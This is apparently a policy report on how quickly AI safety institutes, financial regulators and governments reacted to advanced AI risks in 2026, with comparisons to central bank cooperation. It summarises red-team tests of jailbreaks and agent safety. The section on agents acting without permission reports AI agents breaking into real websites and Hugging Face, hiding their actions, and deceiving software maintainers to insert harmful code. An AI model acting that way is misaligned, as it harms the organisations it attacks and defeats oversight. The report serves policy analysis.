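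The European Union has tried to reduce this dependence by law. Since 11 September 2026, according to WAM, manufacturers of software and hardware have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, as well as severe incidents. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, the same limit that the health regulations set for governments once they have assessed an outbreak. The law allows fines for companies that stay silent, whereas WHO cannot fine a government. The duty would not have alerted anyone to the PHP flaws in August, because nobody was known to be exploiting them yet.

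## The network of AI safety institutes and its bilateral agreements

Ten governments have linked their AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The institutes share methods and results, much as the SARS laboratories did, but their joint tests have been planned exercises, not responses to an emergency. The tests give some idea of how quickly the institutes can work together, but their written agreements matter more for a crisis, since a standing agreement helps only if it covers what the parties will need.

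### From San Francisco to Seoul

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023. Governments at an AI summit in Seoul agreed in May 2024 to connect such institutes, and technical experts met in San Francisco that November to found the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement, but Kenya took the last place in the network, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

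The United States was the network's first chair. Its State and Commerce Departments hosted the founding meeting together, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a fact sheet from NIST, the American standards agency. The network therefore began with a foreign ministry's help, although specialists have done the testing.

*UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) lists the four areas of work in the network's mission statement: research, testing, guidance on interpreting results, and inclusion of countries with less expertise. None of them concerns emergencies. The members also agreed that risk assessments should have six qualities, including transparency and reproducibility, but this agreement did not oblige anyone to carry out an assessment.

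Members met again in Vancouver in July 2025 and in San Diego that December, planned a meeting at India's AI summit in February 2026, and met in Seoul in July 2026. That is about one meeting every five months, less often than central bank governors, who meet every two months.

After the San Diego meeting, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The American and British institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names earlier in 2025.

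Two months later, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points on which members agreed, including that testers should decide what they want to find out before they begin, report their methods so that others can repeat the test, and state how uncertain the results are. The network completed its first best-practice document in July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It advises outside organisations that test AI on choosing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), making results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities. Guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, is due next.

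The network took 20 months from its founding to produce this guidance, while the Basel Committee agreed on the Concordat seven months after it first met. A recent bank failure had pressed the Committee to act quickly, and bank supervision was already an established profession, whereas the institutes were writing guidance for a science that hardly existed.

China is the most important country outside the network. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* (2024) noted that China had attended the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England, a year earlier. Chinese companies now publish some of the most capable models that anyone can download. But China has no obvious counterpart to the institutes. In the Slovene newspaper Delo, Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin describe Chinese oversight as divided among the cyberspace administration, several ministries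 and the planning commission, with much of the technical expertise in private research institutes that cannot demand access to models. Central bankers do have a Chinese counterpart, the governor of the People's Bank of China, who attends the Basel meetings. India and the United Arab Emirates, which both develop large models, are not members of the network either.

### Three joint tests

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first test in October and November 2024. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledges that at least two of the three benchmarks were probably too easy for current models. The institutes wanted to compare their methods, so this did not matter much.

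On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore at first measured the model's accuracy at 89.9%, Britain at 94.8% and the United States at 96.4%. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The experts, who met weekly, then exchanged their code and read the model's answers together. Their programs had differed in how they extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how long an answer they allowed. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, a gain of about 83 of the 1,319 test problems.

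The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, consists of questions about short texts, some of which do not contain the answer. The scores were 73.3 for Britain, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the United States, and this time there was no error to fix. The Americans had spent longer refining their instructions and asked the model to reason before answering, while the other two gave it basic instructions. The British score is closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score is closer to what a determined user could get. If governments had agreed to raise an alarm at 80, only the Americans would have raised it, so it is better to discover such differences before an emergency.

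Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second test, which used two other open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts for it, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. Another AI model graded the responses, and people who knew the languages checked them.

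*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, especially against jailbreaking. The human and automated grades differed for 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15% of the Telugu ones. The automated grader often accepted responses that began with a warning but then gave harmful advice. For example, when asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair, the model mentioned legal considerations but also explained what kind of sample was needed. The automated grader accepted this response, but the human grader did not.

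Differences in national law also complicated grading. Canadian graders noticed that a prompt about infringing the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* made no sense under Canadian law, because the copyright had expired there in 2016. Two institutes could therefore grade the same response differently without either making a mistake.

The second test also covered hacking skills, with more than 130,000 prompts. Having learned from the confusion over the first test, the institutes agreed on the wording of the prompts before they started. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits this with shortening the review.

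The third test dealt with AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks in which an agent could commit fraud or leak private data using simulated tools. In one, a user asks the agent to post messages from a file, and one of the messages contains a password. A safe agent leaves that message out or asks the user first. The institutes prepared about 160 such tasks in nine languages.

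Even in their best languages, the two models behaved safely in only about 57% and 35% of the tasks, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The best results in the earlier test of ordinary conversation were about 99%, although that test used different models and topics. The two automated graders disagreed with people in 23% and 28% of cases, so the institutes could not rely on automated grading alone, which would have saved the most time.

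Britain, Australia and the European Commission's AI Office separately tested two open-weight models on hacking tasks. All three started from the same settings, and each then varied different ones. Doubling the amount of text the agents could process in one attempt brought almost no extra successes. But the agents ran into software faults in 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the test may have underestimated their abilities.

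| Joint work | Start of the count | Published | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | October 2024 | 20 November 2024 | At most seven weeks |
| Second test, first results | San Francisco meeting, 20 November 2024 | 10 February 2025 | 82 days |
| Third test | First results of the second test, 10 February 2025 | Mid-July 2025 | About five months |
| First best-practice document | San Diego meeting, December 2025 | July 2026 | About seven months |

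No event triggered this work, so the intervals are not response times, and their starting dates are approximate. They got longer partly because the work grew, from three institutes using existing benchmarks to nine participants building new tasks. Meetings also seem to have set the pace. The institutes published the first test for the San Francisco meeting, the second for the Paris AI summit and the third for the Vancouver meeting. The SARS laboratories took 30 days to prove the cause of a new disease, but patients were dying while they worked.

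The United States helped lead the first test but was not among the nine participants in the third. UK AISI's accounts of the network's work in February and July 2026 do not mention a fourth test.

### Three agreements with Britain

On 1 April 2024 the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum between their countries' AI safety institutes. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament (2024) says that the two sides "intend" to develop a shared approach to testing, collaborate on research and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. *U.S. and UK Sign AI Safety Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), a summary by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, adds that they can immediately share information about the capabilities and risks of AI systems.

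Governments typically use the word "intend" in documents they do not mean to be legally binding. The institutes still acted on the memorandum within eight months. Hersey (2024) reported in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* that they had jointly tested a model from the American developer Anthropic. They also worked together on the network's first test.

Britain and Australia signed a similar memorandum in Canberra on 25 May 2026. The institutes will share research findings, testing methods and information on the capabilities of the most advanced models, including their use in cyber-attacks. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says that the agreement also makes staff exchanges possible, but mentions no deadline for passing on a warning and no procedure for emergencies.

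In October 2026, Canada and Britain renewed a partnership dating from 2024. In their statement, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer (2026), they promise regular exchanges on capabilities, emerging risks and testing methods, and work on compatible security standards. Sensitive reports can go through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. This comes closest to a standing agreement in the central bankers' sense, because officials already use those channels for other secrets. But the statement sets no deadline either, and the two countries promise only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated testing. Nothing in it suggests that either country could enforce it.

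A swap line specifies the currencies, price and repayment date, so the central banks can act on it the same day. The published terms of the three AI agreements do not specify which discoveries one institute must report to the other, or how soon. An official who finds something alarming in an unreleased model would still have to decide whether the partner may know about it, and then perhaps ask the developer and a minister. The agreements do not remove the need to negotiate, but they may save time by making sure that the officials know each other, a benefit central bankers also attribute to Basel.

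### Money, bosses and powers

The institutes do different jobs at home, and only the EU AI Office can rely on a law to get access to a model.

| | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Science and technology department | Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Who appoints the head | The government | The administration | The Commission |
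| Yearly budget | About $80–90 million | $10–15 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Access to unreleased models | Developers' consent | Developers' consent | Legal powers over models for the EU market |
| Can it give orders? | No | No | Yes, through the Commission |

The budget row gives ranges because the sources disagree. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the American institute's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. Lee and Hedlin put the American budget at $15 million and the British at almost $90 million. By either count, the United States, whose companies build most of the leading models, spends much less on testing them than Britain does. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that the British institute also had more than three times as many staff.

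In May 2026 CAISI, as the American institute was then called, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards so its staff can see what the model could do if misused. But no federal law requires developers to provide a model or report a dangerous ability. The British institute also depends on developers' consent, and in 2026 it lost pre-release access for a time.

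The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers and to restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it. The AI Office exercises these powers as part of the Commission, so it is not legally independent of its political superiors.

None of the three bodies has the independence of a central bank, and the American one has had the least protection. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman, who runs the office above the institute, took over as acting director, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman* (2026). In June the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments. That autumn it became the Center for Advancing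 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters report citing The Information, said that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. The Associated Press reported in November that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians will soften the centre's findings. Others think the centre could gain influence and money by working closer to the president. Its warnings could also reach the White House faster if they did not have to pass through the Commerce Department. But foreign institutes would then be dealing with presidential staff, and could not tell whether silence from Washington meant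 that the testers had found nothing.

Frequent changes in leadership also make personal trust harder to build. Anyone who built a relationship with the American director in early May 2026 had lost it by August.

The members' mandates conflict as well. When the American institute dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, the Commerce Department told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* reported. The EU AI Office, one of its partners in the network, enforces the kind of regulation that Washington has in mind. The two can still agree on how to score a mathematics test, but they will find it harder to agree that an American model is too dangerous to sell, because an American company would bear most of the cost.

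### What should they tell each other?

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) examines what the two institutes closest to the leading developers should pass on to the rest of the network. It argues that sharing helps members agree on the risks, trust each other more, and avoid duplicating work. It also identifies two main dangers. Developers may stop cooperating if an institute spreads their commercial secrets, and a leak could help criminals or rival states.

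Her method is to ask whether the information contains a company's secrets, and whether a leak would help someone build more capable AI or do harm. If both answers are no, the institutes should share it. If either is yes, they should keep it from the network for now, though they may give it to a trusted ally. Unclear cases need a separate decision.

| Default | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share with the network | Lessons on running an institute, testing standards and software, definitions of an AI incident |
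| Decide case by case | Unfinished research, detailed testing methods, risk forecasts, test results after a model's release |
| Do not share with the network | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, model weights |

Thurnherr cautions that a leak becomes more likely as more institutes share a secret. For example, if each institute has a 2% chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of a leak is about 4% with two institutes and about 18% with ten. The methods can also be dangerous, because criminals as well as testers can use a technique for drawing out a model's hidden abilities. She adds that institutes that share everything may all adopt the same flawed method, and that a strategy is harder to abandon once others have built on it.

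The network has mostly followed this pattern. Its joint tests used models that were already public, and its best-practice document covers methods. In February 2026 members still listed what to share as an unresolved question. By July the Canadian institute was arguing for as much openness as possible, except about sensitive material such as data on chemical and biological weapons or successful jailbreaks.

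To respond quickly, though, the institutes would most need the information in the table's last row. If British testers found that an unreleased model could break into hospital computers, other countries would want to know before the release. Under Thurnherr's scheme, Britain might tell Australia, Canada and the United States, but Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, France and the EU would probably have to wait. Legal powers do not fully solve this, since the AI Act also requires European officials to protect companies' trade secrets.

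The scheme also doesn't account for timing. It treats sharing as useful by default and is based only on the risks, so the result is the same in a quiet month as on the day an attack begins. Thurnherr does say that the scheme will need frequent revision, as the two institutes could lose their privileged access or gain the power to compel developers. But keeping information secret for ten weeks while engineers write a patch may be useful, while keeping it secret after attackers have it may do very little good, and an institute protects nobody by waiting for permission to share it at that point.

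## How fast institutes, regulators and leaders reacted to AI in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that could break into computer networks largely by itself. That summer, AI agents attacked real organisations while developers and testers were trying them out. AI institutes, financial regulators and heads of government all had to respond to these events, so their response times can be measured from the same dates.

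### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company did not release the model to the public. It gave access to about 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so they could start repairing their own systems, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*.

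Britain's AI Security Institute published its own tests within a week: Willison (2026) was already discussing them on 14 April in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. In three of ten attempts, it also carried out an entire simulated attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours.

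An attacker can try more than once, so the success rate of a single attempt understates the danger. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance, the probability that at least one of five succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

In mid-May the institute reported that a newer version had succeeded in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). At that rate, an attacker who tried twice would have an 84% chance of succeeding at least once. But ten attempts are a small sample, and nobody was defending the simulated network. The institute would not say whether the model could succeed against a well-defended target.

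The one-week figure makes the institute look somewhat faster than it was. *That Mythos moment*, an article by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, says Anthropic had given the institute early access, so it had probably started testing before the announcement, as pre-release access is meant to allow.

Financial regulators reacted almost as quickly. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators from the G20 countries to share information and agree recommendations. Its members discussed Mythos on 15 April, eight days after the announcement. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, heads the FSB's committee for monitoring risks. He said the board would share what it knew so that everybody had the right information, but that there was "no immediate crisis", according to Business Standard's *Financial Stability Board to share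 insights on Anthropic's Mythos*.

The timing was partly luck, because the IMF and the World Bank were holding their spring meetings in Washington that week. The Bank of England had been similarly lucky in March 1961, when the pound came under pressure just before central bankers held a weekend meeting in Basel. Andrew Bailey, Governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), had not made AI a priority before. The April *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026) asks for closer monitoring of government bonds, asset prices and private credit.

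| Date | Days after 7 April | AI institutes | Financial regulators | Governments and leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week of 7 April | Under 7 | | | US Treasury secretary meets large banks and the Fed's chair |
| By 14 April | At most 7 | Britain publishes its tests | | |
| 15 April | 8 | | FSB members discuss the model | |
| 13 May | 36 | Britain publishes a second test | | |
| By 18 May | At most 41 | | Anthropic agrees to brief FSB members | White House has asked Anthropic not to widen access |
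| 17 June | 71 | | | Leaders and AI executives talk at the G7 summit |
| 7 July | 91 | | ECB tells banks to draw up plans | |
| 28 August | 143 | | Bailey warns the G20 | |
| 31 October | 207 | | Banks' plans due at the ECB | |

### Why regulators outside the United States lacked access

Anthropic feared misuse, so it restricted the model to organisations it chose, most of them American. The White House then asked the company not to distribute the model more widely, and Anthropic agreed, according to a Financial Times report that The Irish Times carried on 18 May. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had called in the heads of large Wall Street banks and the Fed's chair in the week of the announcement.

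Most regulators abroad had to rely on Anthropic's statements and the British tests to judge the threat. Some in Europe complained in April that the company had not kept them informed. François-Louis Michaud, the new head of the European Banking Authority, said his agency was "now contemplating what is the right answer".

Bailey asked Anthropic to tell FSB members what Mythos had revealed about weaknesses in the financial system, and Anthropic had agreed by 18 May. The dates of his request and the briefing are unclear. A briefing could help regulators decide how worried to be, but it was much less useful to a bank than the model itself. JPMorgan Chase could use Mythos to look for flaws in its own software. Euro-area banks still could not do so in July, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA.

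The restriction had a sensible purpose, since a model that finds software flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders, and every additional user could leak it. The FSB's members also include China, which Washington regards as its main rival in AI. But banks everywhere run much of the same software, so once criminals had a comparable model, the excluded countries would face the same attacks with less preparation. IMF officials warned in May that poorer countries could be especially exposed.

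Central banks could not share the model the way the Fed shared dollars in 2008, because a company owned it and the White House influenced who could use it.

### Three central banks disagree

On 7 July, 91 days after the announcement, the ECB became the first of the three large Western central banks to set a public deadline. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB board that supervises the euro area's largest banks, set it in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026). She told the banks' chief executives to submit plans by 31 October for fixing flaws faster, monitoring their networks more closely and checking their suppliers. The ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on computer risks from September to February 2027 to free staff for this work.

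The same day, Bailey called the ECB's warning sensible but said his own approach was "not about issuing edicts". He wanted banks and officials to meet and compare the weaknesses they had found. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, also spoke that day and favoured lighter supervision for lower-risk uses of AI. She was discussing how banks should adopt AI rather than how they should defend themselves against it, so her remarks are not a direct contrast with the ECB's warning.

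The ECB acted later than the Bank of England but was stricter. Buch's letter lists a joint statement that the Bank, the British Treasury and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority issued on the same threat in May. They urged firms to take "active steps" but set no deadline.

The central banks disagreed even though they were in contact. Buch wrote that the ECB was discussing the problem in the G7, the Basel Committee and the FSB. They could disagree because each supervisor can instruct its own banks without anyone's consent, and a bank in London can repair its software before a bank in Paris does. By contrast, Bernanke expected much of the effect of the October 2008 joint rate cut on confidence to come from everyone acting together. Access to the model may also have mattered. Large American banks and the British institute had already used Mythos, so officials in Frankfurt had more reason to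 want written plans from banks that had not, though Buch's letter does not give this as a reason.

The disagreement creates some risk because banks share suppliers. The European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that looks for threats to the whole financial system, warned that trouble could spread quickly through shared software and technology companies. Pape notes in *ECB tells banks* that the euro-area subsidiaries of JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley also had to meet the October deadline. Their parent companies in New York did not have to meet it.

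The Risk Board's own warning was slow to be published. It said that the time to respond to an attack had narrowed from days to minutes, according to Central Banking's *ECB tells banks to plan for AI-related collapse in cyber defences*. The warning is dated 25 June, which the magazine gives as the publication date, but Buch wrote that it came out twelve days later, on the same day as her letter.

Bailey's next letter to the G20, dated 28 August, did focus on AI. The Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026) summarises his request that governments support the safe release of such models "as a priority". The FSB was still considering what it could do within its mandate. On 9 September the BIS published *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), which surveys the threat and regulators' responses. By then five months had passed,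 and only the ECB's step had a binding date.

### AI agents act without permission

On 18 June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health insurance statistics. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that this happened during internal training and evaluation, and that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. OpenAI notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, though the company may not have noticed the breach at once.

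In July nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide what they had done, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible.

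On the morning of 28 July, security staff at Britain's AI Security Institute noticed data leaving a test system, and within about an hour they had stopped the tests and isolated the machines. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of one hacking exercise. In ten of them, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project by deceiving the people who ran it. One of them refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

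The institute disclosed this on 4 August, a week after it noticed, according to Cyber Daily. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on 5 August that relying on detection after the fact would not be enough (*NCSC statement in response to recent incidents resulting from frontier AI evaluations*). Anthropic thanked the institute. OpenAI published its own account and disclosed another incident, in which a model had exploited a real website during a test by the security company Irregular, according to Mint (2026).

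A week is quick for an agency that had to report its own mistake. The institute admitted that it had left internet access open and had not monitored the tests as they ran, and that some of the tasks were faulty. The agents had been misbehaving since 25 July, so up to three days passed before anyone noticed. The incident was also easy to disclose, because the institute held the records itself and did not need to ask a foreign government for them.

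The institute switched off the developers' safety filters for the tests and could not tell when the agent understood that its targets were real, so the figures do not measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

### Did the institutes' network act as a body?

The network does not seem to have acted collectively on either Mythos or the summer's incidents. Its members met in July but published no joint test of Mythos and no joint warning about the agents. In its incident report, the British institute says it told the affected parties, including GitHub, the platform the agents had used. It was working with Anthropic and OpenAI and planned an outside review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The report does not mention the network or any foreign institute.

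Britain may have warned some partners privately, but the published terms of its May memorandum with Australia did not require it to report the incident. The memorandum also could not have helped Australia with its own breach unless OpenAI had told Britain first.

A collective search of past tests might have added more than a collective warning, which would have added little once every other institute could read the public British report. Britain began checking its own tests for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed. If ten members had checked their records together, they could have found out whether the problem was confined to one badly designed exercise, much as the SARS laboratories tested each other's findings on their own patients.

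### Washington withholds models from the British institute

In September the British institute lost access to unreleased American models, and accounts differ about what the White House had asked for. Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by NDTV Profit, that the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until American authorities had judged them secure. The Telegraph reported that the White House had asked developers not to share new models with the institute before release, according to a Reuters summary in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

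If Bloomberg is right, Britain might still have tested a model before the public could use it, provided the Americans finished early enough. If the Telegraph is right, Britain would have had to wait for the release, when a warning is much less useful. The White House and the two companies did not immediately answer Reuters' questions.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its position, and Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the next day that the institute would be able to test the next models. According to the Telegraph, Narayan had lobbied for the change, but he credited a recent summit with King Charles III where ministers and technology executives talked. The institute's technical reputation had not prevented the suspension, though it may have helped his case.

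When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He had reason to be cautious. Earlier in the year the American government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. Bloomberg had also reported that Anthropic had not shared the newest version of Mythos with the institute or explained why.

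Slaughter's point about political tolerance applies even more strongly here. Even with its prime minister's support throughout, the British institute also depended on being tolerated by another country's president.

### The US–China incident channel

On 20 September Bessent and the American trade negotiator Jamieson Greer met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. According to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Deutsche Welle, the Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "communication channel" for such incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel'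 for AI incidents* (2026)). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both from the Chinese side.

The two governments agreed on the proposal in only five days, about as long as the central banks took to improve their swap lines in March 2020. Like central bankers with their Basel meetings, they also had existing talks to use. China's commerce ministry described the New York conversation as part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Finance and trade officials, not AI specialists, settled the matter, and two leaders were about to meet and wanted something to announce.

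However, they agreed on much less than a swap line specifies. In mid-November, according to EconoTimes, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents either side had to report, or what should happen after an alert. Experts who spoke to VOA expected different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an agent's unauthorised entry into websites in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one in Australia would count under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's.

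Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. If an American company took 84 days to tell Washington about a breach in China, even a fast hotline would deliver the news to Beijing twelve weeks late. The United States took a first step on 9 October, when Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

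Before Trump and Xi met in November, Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). At the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters that the two had agreed to "joint guardrails", but nobody explained what these were or when officials would negotiate them (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

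Bessent was more specific about military uses, saying the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement could matter a great deal in a war, but it does not help anyone report a runaway agent. In their reported remarks after the meeting, neither Trump nor Bessent said the incident channel was working.

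The result was thin partly because both countries want to win the competition as well as survive it. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, had already suggested that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could bear.

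### The Paris declaration

On 9 November Emmanuel Macron met with about fifty participants in Paris and by video. They included the leaders of Britain, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland, Bahrain and Sierra Leone, as well as Bessent, researchers and executives from seven companies. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the fullest account of the resulting declaration, describes the meeting as a continuation of talks at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June.

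The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating dangerous models, which would build on the work of the institutes' network. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard form and collect them in a public repository. For serious incidents, they promised to strengthen early warning and to study whether to create a special mechanism for international cooperation. Developers agreed to let qualified outsiders evaluate their systems and to make sure the systems could be shut down.

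The declaration defines the network's job in testing more clearly than before. The arrangements for emergencies remain vaguer, since the signatories only agreed to study a new mechanism. According to Libnanews (2026), the French presidency's statement set no timetable or penalties. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, praised cooperation on assessing risks but stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways. China was not among the governments the French presidency listed.

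Still, the developers' signatures have some value, because the institutes can cite the public promises of Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI when a company refuses access. Those promises would not help much against a refusal from the White House, like the one in September.

### Learning, warning and changing

The summer's incidents have no single obvious starting date. The sequence below counts from 28 July, when the British institute detected its own incident.

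| Date | Days after 28 July | AI institutes | Financial regulators | Governments and leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | 0 | Britain detects the incident and stops its tests | | |
| 4 August | 7 | Britain tells the public | | |
| 28 August | 31 | | Bailey's letter on AI risks | |
| September | 35 to 64 | Britain loses pre-release access | | White House asks developers to withhold models |
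| 25 September | 59 | | | US and China agree on an incident channel |
| 9 October | 73 | | | US task force says developers must report incidents |
| 12 October | 76 | Britain announces renewed access | | |
| 9 November | 104 | | | Paris declaration |

Counting from the attack on Hugging Face would add about two weeks to every interval. Bailey's letter fits the table only loosely. It came a month after the British incident, but the FSB's summary mentions no particular incident, and Bailey had been worried about the models since April.

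The British institute learned faster than any other public body outside the United States. It tested Mythos before most foreign regulators knew what to ask, and it found its own runaway agents within days. Its advantage came from access to the models. The ECB, with far more staff, money and legal power, still had to rely on what others told it. Much of the institute's lead disappeared when it lost that access in September.

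It also gave the fastest official warnings, in about a week both times. Private organisations were faster. Anthropic announced the danger of Mythos itself, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems three days after it ended. A company was also responsible for the longest delay, in the Australian case, and no public body had the information to shorten it.

None of these warnings forced anyone outside the institute to act. The institute could stop its own tests within an hour and redesign them, but it could only advise banks, software companies and foreign governments. The ECB could give orders but took three months to do so. It then gave banks almost four more months to write plans, while the models kept improving. That pace may have been reasonable, because Macklem was right in April that no attack was under way, and rushed repairs can break a bank's systems. The central banks'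 record in March 2020 suggests they would have moved faster if banks had been failing.

The White House made changes fastest. It had limited the distribution of Mythos by the middle of May, seven weeks before the ECB's letter, and in September it ended the British institute's access to models with a request to two companies. It could act quickly because it needed no foreign consent and, apparently, no new law. It did need China's consent to set up a channel between them. It got the channel in five days, but two months later the White House still had not said who would answer it. The Mythos limits and the September request both reduced the number of people abroad who could examine the models.

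## Whether AI safety institutes could become as fast

The table lists the cases from fastest to slowest. Time is measured from the trigger to the decision unless a row gives another starting point. "Norms" means the people involved already agreed on the remedy. "Agreements" means they already had a usable arrangement before the crisis.

| Case | Response time | Decision | Whose consent | Causes present |
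|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar line for the ECB, 2001 | 1 day | New swap line | Fed and ECB | Meetings, norms, independence |
| Lapsed dollar lines, May 2010 | 1 day from the request | Lines reopened | Fed and its partners | Meetings, norms, independence |
| Support for Powell, 2026 | 2 days | Joint statement | Each signatory | Meetings, norms, independence |
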